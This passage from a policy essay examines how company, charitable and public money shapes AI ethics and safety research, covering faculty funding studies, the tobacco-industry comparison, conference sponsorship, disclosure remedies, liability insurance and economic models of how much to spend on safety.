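Abdalla and Abdalla conclude that most AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money". But ethics faculty were no more dependent on direct company money than their colleagues in AI, since 58% of each group had taken it. On the wider measure of ties, ethics faculty do rank higher, with 32 of 33 having a tie compared with 88% of AI faculty. At the AI faculty's rate, 29 of the 33 would have had one, and a difference of three people could easily be chance.

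The unknown cases matter more, since a third of the ethics researchers had too little information online to classify. If none of them had taken direct company money, the share would fall from 58% to 39%, and if all of them had, it would rise to 71%. The method probably pushes the percentages up, because one mention of a Google award on a sparse web page is enough for a "yes", while a "no" requires a page detailed enough to rule out such awards. That may be why only one of the 49 ethics researchers was classified as having no ties. Still, at least 32 of the 49 (65%) had some tie to these companies.

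The table of AI faculty with any tie also contains a mistake. Its four university rows add up to 61 yes, 6 no and 36 unknown, but the total row gives 75, 10 and 50. The rows for Stanford and Berkeley are identical to those in the table for ethics researchers, so someone probably copied them by accident. The total row is probably right, since it covers the same 135 people as the table of direct funding.

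A bigger problem is that the study counts a small prize from 15 years ago the same as a grant that pays for half a laboratory. It measures how many professors have ever had ties to these companies, but not how much they depend on them now or whether the money changed their work.

Company money looks much less important in a count of papers. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify funders. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, public and non-profit bodies funded 51%, and the rest listed no funder. Most professors can have taken company money at some point even if it pays for only a small part of their research, because they publish many papers over a career. These figures cover AI as a whole, not just ethics, and leave out gifts that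 researchers forgot to acknowledge. But they suggest that a university researcher is far more likely to rely on a research council or a charity than on a company like Google.

### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla took their title from Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit scientists to cast doubt on the dangers of second-hand smoke. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, American tobacco companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to cooperate with those who protect public health, and they set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent research. By 1986 the council boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

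Most of this money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often decided which projects to fund, and they rejected any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They favoured research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. In a 1990 trial, the industry showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools it had supported. Its motives became clear only when lawsuits forced it to release internal documents.

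The brothers argue that technology companies can gain the same four benefits from funding universities: a better public image, influence over universities' decisions, influence over the questions researchers study, and academics who will support the companies' positions. A leaked document from October 2020 supports the last of these. According to the New Statesman, it showed that Google planned to use "academic allies" to resist European competition rules. Other leaked documents show that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google, said that the company fired her after she resisted its efforts to suppress a paper on language models. The last two cases are the clearest evidence of pressure on AI research, but they involved Google's employees, who have much less freedom than a professor with a Google grant.

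Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge several limits to their comparison of technology companies with tobacco companies. They can't prove that technology companies intend to influence academics, because no lawsuit has produced the necessary documents. They also concede that most people think these companies have done more good than harm, and that it is harder to show that an algorithm has damaged society than that cigarettes have killed a smoker. They say they chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because early readers refused to believe that funding could affect research at all.

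That tactic may have made the paper easier to dismiss. Academics at one conference rejected it as "conspiratorial", which seems unfair, since the brothers say repeatedly that money can have influence without anyone planning it. Mohamed Abdalla said in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (2020), that companies weren't evil but were following the profit motive. But the most damning part of the tobacco story is that lawyers vetoed research on the central question, and nobody has produced comparable evidence about company grants for AI ethics.

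### Institutes, conferences and fairness grants

Companies also fund organisations that bring researchers together. In 2016, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded the Partnership on AI to study how AI affects society, and more than 100 organisations eventually joined. Some non-profit participants complained that they had no power in it and only lent it legitimacy. The human rights group Access Now left in 2020, saying it had not seen the partnership change its corporate members' attitudes. The partnership's director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that changing large companies takes time.

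The Vector Institute in Toronto gets about a third of its money from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla note that it has said little about the ethical problems its sponsors cause. They think fear of losing that money must have some effect, though they admit there could be other reasons. The institute also helped pay for Mohamed Abdalla's doctoral research, so at least some of its money went to a critic of the industry.

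Large technology companies helped fund the ethics conference FAccT in each of its first three years. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) reports that some participants found the industry's role troubling. One warned against giving company researchers key positions, and another thought companies could use parts of the research to make harmful systems look legitimate.

Companies commonly sponsor computer science conferences. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) recorded 19,124 sponsorships at 172 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, and all but four of the conferences had a company sponsor at some point. A computer vision conference in 2017 had more than 100 sponsors. Sponsorship of machine learning and computer vision conferences rose sharply after 2015, while the number of different companies sponsoring theory conferences fell. Overall sponsorship fell slightly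 after 2020, perhaps because many conferences moved online. Companies pay for the subjects that interest them, but Wang did not examine whether sponsors affect which papers a conference accepts.

The organisers of a conference may have more influence than its sponsors. Abdalla and Abdalla checked who organised the ethics workshops at NeurIPS from 2015 to 2019. All but one had an organiser with a current or recent job at a large technology company. The exception, a workshop on financial services, featured the heads of AI at four big banks. Organisers choose the speakers and the subject, so a privacy workshop run by Google researchers could focus more on keeping data secure than on whether a company should collect it.

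Grants for fairness research raise a similar question. Amazon had no say in who won grants from its joint programme with the National Science Foundation, which is a real safeguard. But the company still helped to pay for work on fairness in AI rather than, for example, the market power of companies like Amazon.

### What company researchers study

If company money shapes research, people who work for companies should study different things from people who don't. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help pick out the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability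 and sort them into eight topics. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution received credit for its share of the authors.

Company researchers concentrated on work done before a product's release, especially alignment and model testing. University researchers did most of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies therefore neglect the harm their products do once millions of people use them. They found no paper from either group on addiction or emotional attachment to AI systems, although families had already sued one chatbot company over teenagers who harmed themselves.

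Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to eight high-risk areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and false statements by models. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of them. The gap comes from medicine, finance and misinformation, which together account for about 4.0% of university papers and 1.7% of company papers. The other five areas together made up a slightly larger share of company papers (2.9%) than of university papers (2.2%), mainly because companies published a lot on false statements and coding errors. That fits a commercial explanation quite well, since customers complain about an assistant that invents facts.

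But these counts are a weak measure of research on harm. Any paper with the word "finance" in its summary counted, yet only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medicine papers were also safety papers. A university paper on using AI to summarise hospital notes could therefore widen the apparent gap without examining any danger. Companies devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16% compared with 12%, so the gap does not show that they avoid the subject.

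*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the companies' focus on work before release as evidence that their dominance is already changing safety research. That goes too far, because the focus has several other possible explanations. Company researchers can change how a model is trained, which few academics can do, while many universities have medical schools nearby. People who worry most about alignment may choose to work at Anthropic, while those who worry about discrimination may stay in universities. Companies may also study their products after release and keep the results private. Strauss and colleagues themselves attribute the focus to commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts catastrophic risks first.

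The study also compares researchers by employer, not by funder. Some of the university researchers presumably had company grants, and the study groups them with colleagues who had none, so it can't show whether a grant from Google changes what a Stanford professor decides to study.

### How money can shape a field without changing anyone's mind

A funder can change a field just by choosing whom to support. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". Suppose 100 researchers study the harm done by a social network and each publishes one paper a year. Half blame the company's design and half blame users' behaviour. The company gives grants to 25 of those who blame users, which lets each of them publish two papers a year. The field now produces 75 papers a year that blame users and 50 that blame the company.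 Every researcher is honest and nobody has changed their mind, but a politician who reads the literature will think most of the evidence points to users.

The effect can grow over time because researchers with more papers get better jobs, train more students and review other people's work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of drug companies that supported scientists whose methods tended to make drugs for irregular heartbeats look safe and effective. Many of those scientists then became prominent in the field.

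Some of the same researchers later looked for this pattern in real papers. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals. They searched for authors who had recently received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked for one of them, or written a paper with their employees. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers revealed one to readers.

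The papers with company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would direct pressure. It could even arise without any influence, if people who study users need more help from companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether company ties change researchers' priorities or companies support researchers who already share the companies' priorities. Their study covers social media rather than AI, but it is more informative than the faculty counts because it compares the topics of papers with and without ties.

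Research on language technology has closer links to AI companies. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. About nine in ten of these papers also had authors from outside industry, so companies and universities mostly work together. Bosten and Kleinberg use a strict definition that counts every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, which does not show whether the research is biased.

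One proposed way to test whether company ties shape research is to compare what people publish before and after they join a company. The comparison would need a control group of similar professors without company posts, because many people changed subject after ChatGPT appeared. If a professor studied biased hiring software until 2022, took a company post and then switched to alignment, the post might look responsible, but the professor might have switched anyway.

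Evidence from other industries makes it plausible that funding affects AI research. In nutrition, one review found that studies fully funded by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions as studies with no industry money. This may not carry over fully because, unlike a study of a soft drink, much AI ethics research, such as a new mathematical definition of fairness, has no result that clearly helps or hurts the sponsor. In AI ethics, funding is more likely to influence which questions researchers ask than what they conclude.

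### Influence through computing power

Companies can also shape research through the compute they provide. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. A frontier lab uses many thousands of GPUs.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that projects with more GPU power were more likely to appear at top conferences. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) disputes that more computing power makes a paper more influential. In its 2025 data, over a third of the language papers that reported a GPU count used only one or two. But it found that the papers with the most computing power were concentrated in work on AI agents,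 computer code and large language models.

A gift of compute is likely to favour some subjects even if the donor attaches no conditions. A team that receives 1,000 hours on a company's best chips will probably run experiments on large models. It can't use those hours to pay for the salaries and travel needed to interview people who lost benefits because of an algorithm's mistake.

### The same test for charities

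Charities, like companies, can shape research by choosing whom to fund, even though they have no product to defend. A donor who fears that people will lose control of AI will naturally support researchers who share that fear. A few donors provide most of the money for AI safety, so their preferences could have a large effect on the field. The Pentagon's calls for proposals can similarly draw academics towards military problems.

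Roytburg and Miller write that effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, has heavily influenced the direction of AI safety. They trace several of the field's technical problems to stories about catastrophe. For example, research on the unwanted side effects of an AI system is related to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at everyone's expense. In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues studied the community by observing its forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found that close networks and shared jargon gave the group influence but created a risk that everyone would think alike.

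None of this separates the effect of money from the effect of ideas. Moskovitz and Tallinn support research on catastrophic risks because they find the arguments for it convincing, and many of the researchers were convinced before anyone paid them. The case for donor influence is stronger for institutions, because Open Philanthropy's money helped to start both the Center for Human-Compatible AI and CSET. It is weaker for recent papers, because only 16% of the safety papers at three leading conferences in 2026 had a visible link to the specialist safety organisations and funders.

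In one direct example, a charity called the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation for a grant to the researcher John Wentworth because of his public statements. Other applicants will have noticed, and some may now be more careful about what they write. A company that did the same to a critic would face accusations of censorship, and it seems reasonable to hold a charity to the same standard.

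Company and charitable funding aren't always easy to separate. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a report in The Intercept that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, took advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should support. A grant from that foundation would not by itself give a professor a formal tie to Google.

Critics of the industry have funders too. The Omidyar Network, the Sloan Foundation and the McGovern Foundation, all philanthropic organisations, helped to pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues. Omidyar also helped to create the $27 million fund for AI ethics in 2017, so it has already supported the kind of research that Strauss and colleagues say is scarce. Google once dismissed the work of a group that had criticised its links with academics, on the grounds that the group took money from Oracle, a rival. The same argument would apply to research that Google funds.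 In both cases the funding is a good reason to check the work closely, but not enough to reject it.

### Do the usual safeguards work?

In the social media study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found recent company ties for 42% of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests. They don't accuse anyone of lying, and many authors may not have realised that a past grant counted. Many researchers think it is enough to disclose who paid them. Full disclosure would let readers discount a finding that Meta paid for, but it wouldn't change the choice of topics, and studies that nobody had the money to do would still be missing.

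Peer review has the same weakness. Reviewers can spot errors in a paper, but they don't see the questions researchers decided not to ask. Medicine had peer review throughout the tobacco industry's campaign. Reviewers can also have company ties. Of the 82 reviewers journals had named for the social media papers, about 30% had ties recent enough to require disclosure. Few reviewers agree to have their names published, so this group may not be typical.

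Some companies promise not to interfere with the results of research they fund. In October 2026, OpenAI announced support for outside groups of mathematicians and left them free to reach their own conclusions. *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (2026) accepts that such arrangements can leave academics in charge, but warns that research that shows off a company's abilities may get special support while other questions become harder to pursue. Recipients who hope for a second grant also have a reason not to offend the donor, whatever the terms of the first.

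The computer scientist Rediet Abebe, who decided to refuse money from Google, told a 2020 conference panel that one person might be able to keep funding separate from research, but "in aggregate there's going to be an influence". Her argument depends on many people taking money from the same source, so it is more persuasive for a subject in which companies pay for half the work than for AI research as a whole, where they paid for about a tenth of the papers.

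The best argument for working with companies is that only they can provide some of the evidence. An academic can't study how a chatbot affects millions of users without records of their conversations. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews in which experts on AI safety and ethics questioned the rigour and neutrality of company research, but it also stresses the value of companies' data and talent. Abdalla and Abdalla agree that critical work is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets.

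Access on a company's terms can mislead researchers, though. Meta worked with academics to study its effects on the 2020 American election. The experiments could not have happened without Meta's cooperation, but the academics needed its approval for them, and the project's outside observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". During the study, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content users saw, so the experiments may not have measured the effects of Facebook as it normally was. Meta did not disclose these measures when the results came out, so reviewers could not allow for them.

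### Comparing the remedies

Better disclosure is the easiest remedy. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a simple statement or checkbox for everyone who submits a paper to the main language conferences, which had no such requirement. Abdalla and Abdalla would go further and require all researchers to post their complete funding history online. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) want journals to check declarations and punish failures, if necessary by retracting papers. Checking seems essential, given how many existing declarations were wrong. It would also remove most of the "unknown" cases that weaken studies like *The Grey Hoodie Project*.

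Abdalla and Abdalla suggest a more drastic change, separating AI ethics from computer science much as bioethics is separate from medicine. Engineers could still take company money for technical problems, but ethicists would have to be financially independent, so someone else would need to pay their salaries. This would protect ethicists from a department head who worries about upsetting a sponsor. But it would also move them further from the people who build the systems, and safety and ethics researchers already have too little contact.

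Strauss and colleagues want companies to provide privacy-protected records of how their systems behave in use. Approved academics would get limited samples, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies and researchers would both have some legal protection. The European Union's Digital Services Act has begun to require similar access to data from online platforms. Such rules would make it much easier for researchers to criticise a company, because they would no longer need its goodwill to get the evidence, but the rules would do little to help academics who lack the money to analyse the data.

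Academics who still want to work with companies could negotiate better terms. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) points out that companies have more bargaining power and better legal advice than mathematicians. It calls for access to lawyers, codes of professional practice, and research laboratories that are financially independent of industry. A university lawyer could, for example, insist on the right to publish results the company dislikes. That would help with a dispute over a particular project, but not with a company's choice of which projects to offer.

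Mohamed Abdalla's proposal for a central body most directly addresses companies' power to choose whom they fund. Companies would pay into the body, and it would decide which researchers at elite universities received the money. How well this limited companies' influence would depend heavily on the details. The UK's Alignment Project already pools money from several companies, but it lets backers score applications, so they can still influence who wins. Abdalla was not optimistic about his idea because he expected the many senior computer scientists with close ties to the industry to resist it.

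A central body could also help settle whether money changes research, because it would have records of everyone who applied. Researchers could follow applicants who narrowly won funding and those who narrowly missed it for several years, and compare their subjects, their conclusions and their willingness to criticise the companies that paid. The two groups would have started out very similar, so a lasting difference between them would be much better evidence of influence than a count of professors with company ties.

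## Should the public pay for safety research, and how much?

Researchers who want to study AI companies without depending on them need another source of money, and Hibbard thought the public should provide more of it. The usual economic argument for public funding is that companies will spend too little on safety research even when it is well worth the cost.

### Why companies may pay too little

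Suppose a reliable method for detecting hidden aims in AI models would cost $10 million to develop. Five labs compete at the frontier, and each would gain $4 million from the method because its products would fail less often. Everyone else would gain $50 million from avoided harm. The method is worth $70 million in total, but a lab that paid for it alone would spend $10 million to gain $4 million, so none would. If a government paid, society would gain a net $60 million.

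If a lab did pay, the remaining $66 million would be a spillover, a benefit to people who did not pay. Once published, the method would also be a public good, because any number of labs could use it at once and nobody could easily stop those that had not paid. The lab could keep the method secret, but then most of the $70 million would be lost.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace. It gives the example of AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

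*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies the spillover argument to only some kinds of frontier AI safety research. A company that stopped its models from inventing facts would win customers, so competition already encourages that work. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage, and a company racing for market share may not survive long enough to benefit. Trout therefore expects companies to neglect exploratory research on catastrophic risks most of all.

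As evidence, Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. When the examples of safety research included biased AI decisions, about as many wanted a higher priority, but fewer wanted it to be "much" higher. This fits Trout's view that catastrophic risks are the most neglected, but the survey measured researchers' opinions, not company spending. Anthropic, for example, already funds a great deal of safety research without a subsidy. That is consistent with the economic argument, which is only that labs will spend less on safety research than it is worth to society.

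### When companies would pay anyway

The argument for public funding fails if one lab would gain enough to pay for the research itself. If a lab had many customers in banking and would gain $12 million from the method, it would spend the $10 million, and the other labs would benefit for free. A government grant would then fund research that was going to happen anyway, and the lab could spend the $10 million it saved on making its models more powerful.

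Public funders can reduce this risk by choosing subjects with little commercial value, such as how to keep control of a model that may be untrustworthy. Britain's Challenge Fund asks applicants to propose work that would not happen without its money, but this is hard to check, and applicants have an obvious reason to claim it. Replacing charitable money would be less wasteful. If a government took over some of Coefficient Giving's grants, Coefficient could fund something else, and the field would depend less on one donor.

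The five labs could also share the cost at $2 million each, which would leave each of them $2 million ahead. But a lab that refused would do better, because it would get the method for free while the other four paid $2.5 million each. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) identifies this kind of free-riding as an obstacle to safety investment, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. The AI Safety Fund shows that companies can cooperate, though so far only on a small scale.

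Even if the labs cooperated perfectly, they would not count the benefit to everyone else. If the method cost $30 million, they would not develop it, because together they would gain only $20 million. Society would miss out on a net gain of $40 million.

Liability law can correct this by making labs pay for the harm they cause. If each lab had to pay for a fifth of the $50 million in harm, the method would be worth $14 million to each of them, so any one of them would have reason to develop it. However, a company can't pay more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Victims must also be able to trace the harm to a particular lab, and after the worst catastrophes there might be nobody left to sue.

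### Compulsory insurance

Trout suggests requiring frontier labs to insure themselves against catastrophes. A single insurer covering all five labs would pay claims whichever one caused the harm. If the law made labs liable for half of the $50 million, the method would save this insurer $25 million in claims, so the insurer would have good reason to spend $10 million on the research. It could recover the cost through premiums, and no lab could avoid paying its share.

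American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and sets premiums partly by what the inspectors find. Trout would like AI to have a similar specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. It would cover a few large developers for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude.

A badly designed law could achieve very little. Trout describes one that covers many companies and many small accidents, with policies that pay out at most about $100 million. Insurers would compete on price and learn about the risk only as accidents happened. The largest companies would buy cover from their own subsidiaries, which would have no more reason than their parent companies to pay for shared safety research.

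Even a good law would leave gaps:

- Insurers have little reason to fund entirely new ways of building AI that don't affect their customers' current products.
- If courts judge companies by the normal standards of their industry, a monopoly insurer may prefer not to fund research that raises those standards.
- Insurers have coped fairly well with dangers they knew about, such as nuclear accidents, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long closures during the Covid-19 pandemic caught them unprepared.

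For these reasons, insurance could pay for some safety research but is a poor substitute for public funding of early, speculative work. Trout agrees that public grants "remain essential". Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. The company did not fund the paper but could benefit from a law like this.

### Independence and democratic control

Public funding might be justified even if companies spent enough, because whoever pays can influence which questions researchers study. In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) argued that research on how commercial AI affects society could use "more neutral funding directly accountable to voters". They also wanted the United States to increase civilian AI research substantially relative to defence and intelligence research. They thought civilian funding was more likely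 to help with problems in health and energy, and noted that some researchers took military money only "grudgingly".

Brundage and Bryson also made the public-good argument, and the neglected subjects they listed included control of advanced AI, transparency, ethics, privacy and forecasting. They said researchers then did most of this work in their own time or with private money. Brundage worked on the article with a grant from NSF, a source of the kind of civilian funding he recommended.

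Brundage and Bryson warned that money alone might not achieve much. Their example was the programme on the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics within the Human Genome Project, the international effort to map human DNA. They wrote that people widely believed the programme had changed neither policy nor the science. They cited no evaluation, so this is evidence of the programme's reputation more than its results.

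Their remedy was to make ethics part of technical projects wherever possible. For example, a grant for software that prioritizes hospital patients for treatment could pay for an ethicist from the start, who could question the ranking method while the engineers can still change it. They also wanted grants to pay for teaching ethics to the students who work on the projects.

Abdalla and Abdalla propose separating AI ethics from computer science. An ethicist who works closely with engineers may find it harder to say that nobody should build their product. Public funding would ease this pressure because neither the ethicist nor the engineers would depend on a company that sells the product. A government could also fund both ethics research done with engineers and ethics research done separately.

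But governments have their own interests. The Pentagon wants reliable weapons, a British minister presented alignment research as a way to get more people to use AI, and NSF cancelled grants that did not fit a new administration's aims. Voters have only weak control over this, since few people choose a government for its research grants. Legislators can question the officials who award those grants, but they have no similar power over a private donor. Having several public, charitable and company funders would offer more protection than relying on one, because a researcher turned down by one funder could try another.

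Some other policies may do more good than research grants. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022) compared nine policies and recommended that federal agencies give high priority to supporting responsible AI research. Hadley expected more benefit from auditing AI systems before release and holding organisations accountable afterwards, though both would be harder to introduce. These rankings rely on judgement, and the policies can support each other. Hadley points out that auditors will need tests and methods that don't exist yet, and someone has to pay to develop them.

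### A third of research budgets

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in 2024. The paper's list of research problems includes honesty, robustness, bias, tests for dangerous abilities, and defences against misuse, which covers most of what Hibbard meant by ethical AI.

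They justified the proposal by the size of the risks and by the small share of AI publications about safety, which they put at 1% to 3%. They gave no calculation showing why safety should get a third of the funding instead of a tenth or a half. They described the proposed safety spending as "comparable" to spending on capabilities, which suggests they wanted the two efforts to be similar in size.

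A third of the estimated $203 billion that American companies will spend on AI research and development in 2026 would be about $68 billion. Charities' planned safety spending for the year and Anthropic's safety compute together total $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Safety spending would therefore have to grow about thirtyfold, or somewhat less if the total included what OpenAI and Google already spend, which is unknown.

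Some governments are much closer to the one-third target than others. In the UK, the AI Security Institute could receive £360 million between 2026 and 2030, compared with the £533 million that would be a third of UK Research and Innovation's planned direct spending on AI over the same period. In the US, a third of NSF's yearly AI spending would be more than $230 million, over ten times the total funding promised through its safety programme.

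There are too few safety researchers to absorb a sudden increase to $68 billion. At $600,000 each, the highest cost per employee in McAleese's estimate, that sum would pay for about 113,000 researchers. If three-quarters of the money went to computing, the rest would still pay for about 28,000. Training that many people would take years, and in the meantime employers would mostly bid up the pay of researchers already in the field.

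At today's much lower level of spending, money seems to be the tighter limit. The Alignment Project funded 60 of its more than 800 applications. Many of the rejected applications may have been weak, but if a third of them deserved support, the fund could have made five times as many grants. Governments may still struggle to hire experts for their own institutes. Brundage and Bryson pointed out that companies paid far more, and suggested copying an American energy research agency that can hire quickly and at competitive salaries.

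A fixed share would also encourage companies to relabel existing work, such as instruction training, as safety research.

Bengio and colleagues suggested prizes and advance market commitments as alternatives to ordinary grants. In an advance market commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes one that meets an agreed standard. For example, a government could promise $50 million for a test that finds hidden aims in 95% of the models where independent experts have planted them. Taxpayers would pay nothing if every attempt failed. Such a commitment works best when the goal is easy to define, so it wouldn't suit a philosopher studying what fairness requires. It also favours organisations that can afford to work for years before anyone pays them.

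### What safety might be worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asked how much people should be willing to pay to avoid a catastrophe that kills everyone. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person. How much a country should spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

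In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. They should keep moving money to risk reduction until another dollar would do as much good in either use. This gives the main equation:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

- s is the share of income that people spend on reducing the risk, so the left side compares that spending with consumption.
- η (eta) is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
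- δ (delta) is the risk of extinction at that level of spending.
- V is the value of people's remaining lives, measured in years of consumption.

Jones first tries cautious values. If η is 0.01, the risk is 1% and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, the right side comes to 0.018. People should then spend about 1.8% of their income on reducing the risk.

In the full model, extinction can happen only once, at the end of ten years, with a probability of 1% if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. People's future lives count for slightly less than their present ones, and future generations don't count at all. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

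The table shows how the answer changes when Jones alters one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

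Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did too little to reduce it. For example, if the original risk is 0.1% and the other assumptions stay the same, even the first dollar does more good when spent on consumption than on reducing the risk.

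The weakest part of the model is the effectiveness of spending. Jones's rough calculation assumes an η of 0.01, while the full model gives 0.275, and neither number comes from measuring what safety research has achieved. The proportion of runs with an answer of zero also depends on the ranges that Jones chose. The model is useful for working out what a person's beliefs about the risk and the research imply, but not for checking whether those beliefs are right.

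The model also doesn't produce a research budget. Jones compares AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP, so the cost of slowing AI development could also count as spending. According to DT Next's *Future-proofing*, Jones doesn't suggest how to use the money, which could pay for lawyers and diplomats as well as scientists. The model doesn't split the spending between taxpayers and companies, either.

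Gilson (2026) reports that 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. That is about one and a half times what American companies will spend on all AI research and development in 2026, by the estimate above. It would be very hard to spend that much on safety research alone. A third of the companies' spending, the share Bengio and colleagues propose, would be about 0.2% of GDP. Jones told Gilson that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now", which is easier to defend than any exact figure. Known safety spending for 2026 is less than 0.01% of American GDP, so modest confidence that the research works is enough to justify a large increase.

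Jones also raised the possibility of funding safety research with a tax on GPUs. If companies bought $300 billion of these chips in a year, a 1% tax would raise $3 billion, more than the known safety spending for 2026. The tax would fall on those who build the most powerful systems, though a government might want to exempt universities.

However, a flat tax on chips would not encourage companies to be careful, because a reckless lab would pay the same as a careful one with the same number of chips. Trout makes a similar criticism of an American oil-spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed charge on each barrel. A chip tax could raise money for research, but it would have to work alongside liability or regulation.

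### Taking the compute from customers or from capability research

A government could also make companies use more of their own compute for safety, which would cost taxpayers little. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively suggests that frontier companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start lower, at perhaps 5%, and rise if the rules worked. Companies could also meet it by donating compute to outside non-profits.

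Gan built a mathematical model to work out who should give up the compute. In the model, a lab starts out using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Over 18 months, its AI progresses from fully automating coding to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything. The danger grows as the AI becomes more capable, and safety research reduces all later danger. A regulator wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe as much as possible while limiting how much service customers lose.

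If the regulator takes compute from customers, they get less service during the 18 months, but new models still arrive on time. If it takes compute from capability research, customers keep their current service but wait longer for better models. Capability research also ends later, so its compute takes longer to become available for other uses. In return, safety researchers get more time before each new level of danger. Halving the compute for capability research would extend the 18 months to about 22.

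The better choice depends on how much compute customers could use after capability research ends. Gan's threshold is 63.5% of the total. If customers could use all the freed compute, their share would rise to 95%. They would then lose a lot from a delay, and taking the extra safety compute from them at the start would be the smaller loss. If the freed chips suited customers badly and their share stayed at 45%, they would lose little from a delay, and capability research should give up some compute too.

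In the main scenario, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months. The best plan that takes compute only from customers starts by putting more than a third of all compute into safety research, then gradually lowers that share back to 5%. It cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Doing most of the safety work early helps because each discovery reduces the risk from then on.

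Gan took the 75% starting risk from the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an example, not a forecast. If the starting risk is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%, and the threshold remains 63.5%. The assumed level of risk therefore affects how much the policy achieves but not who should give up compute.

Other assumptions change the threshold a great deal:

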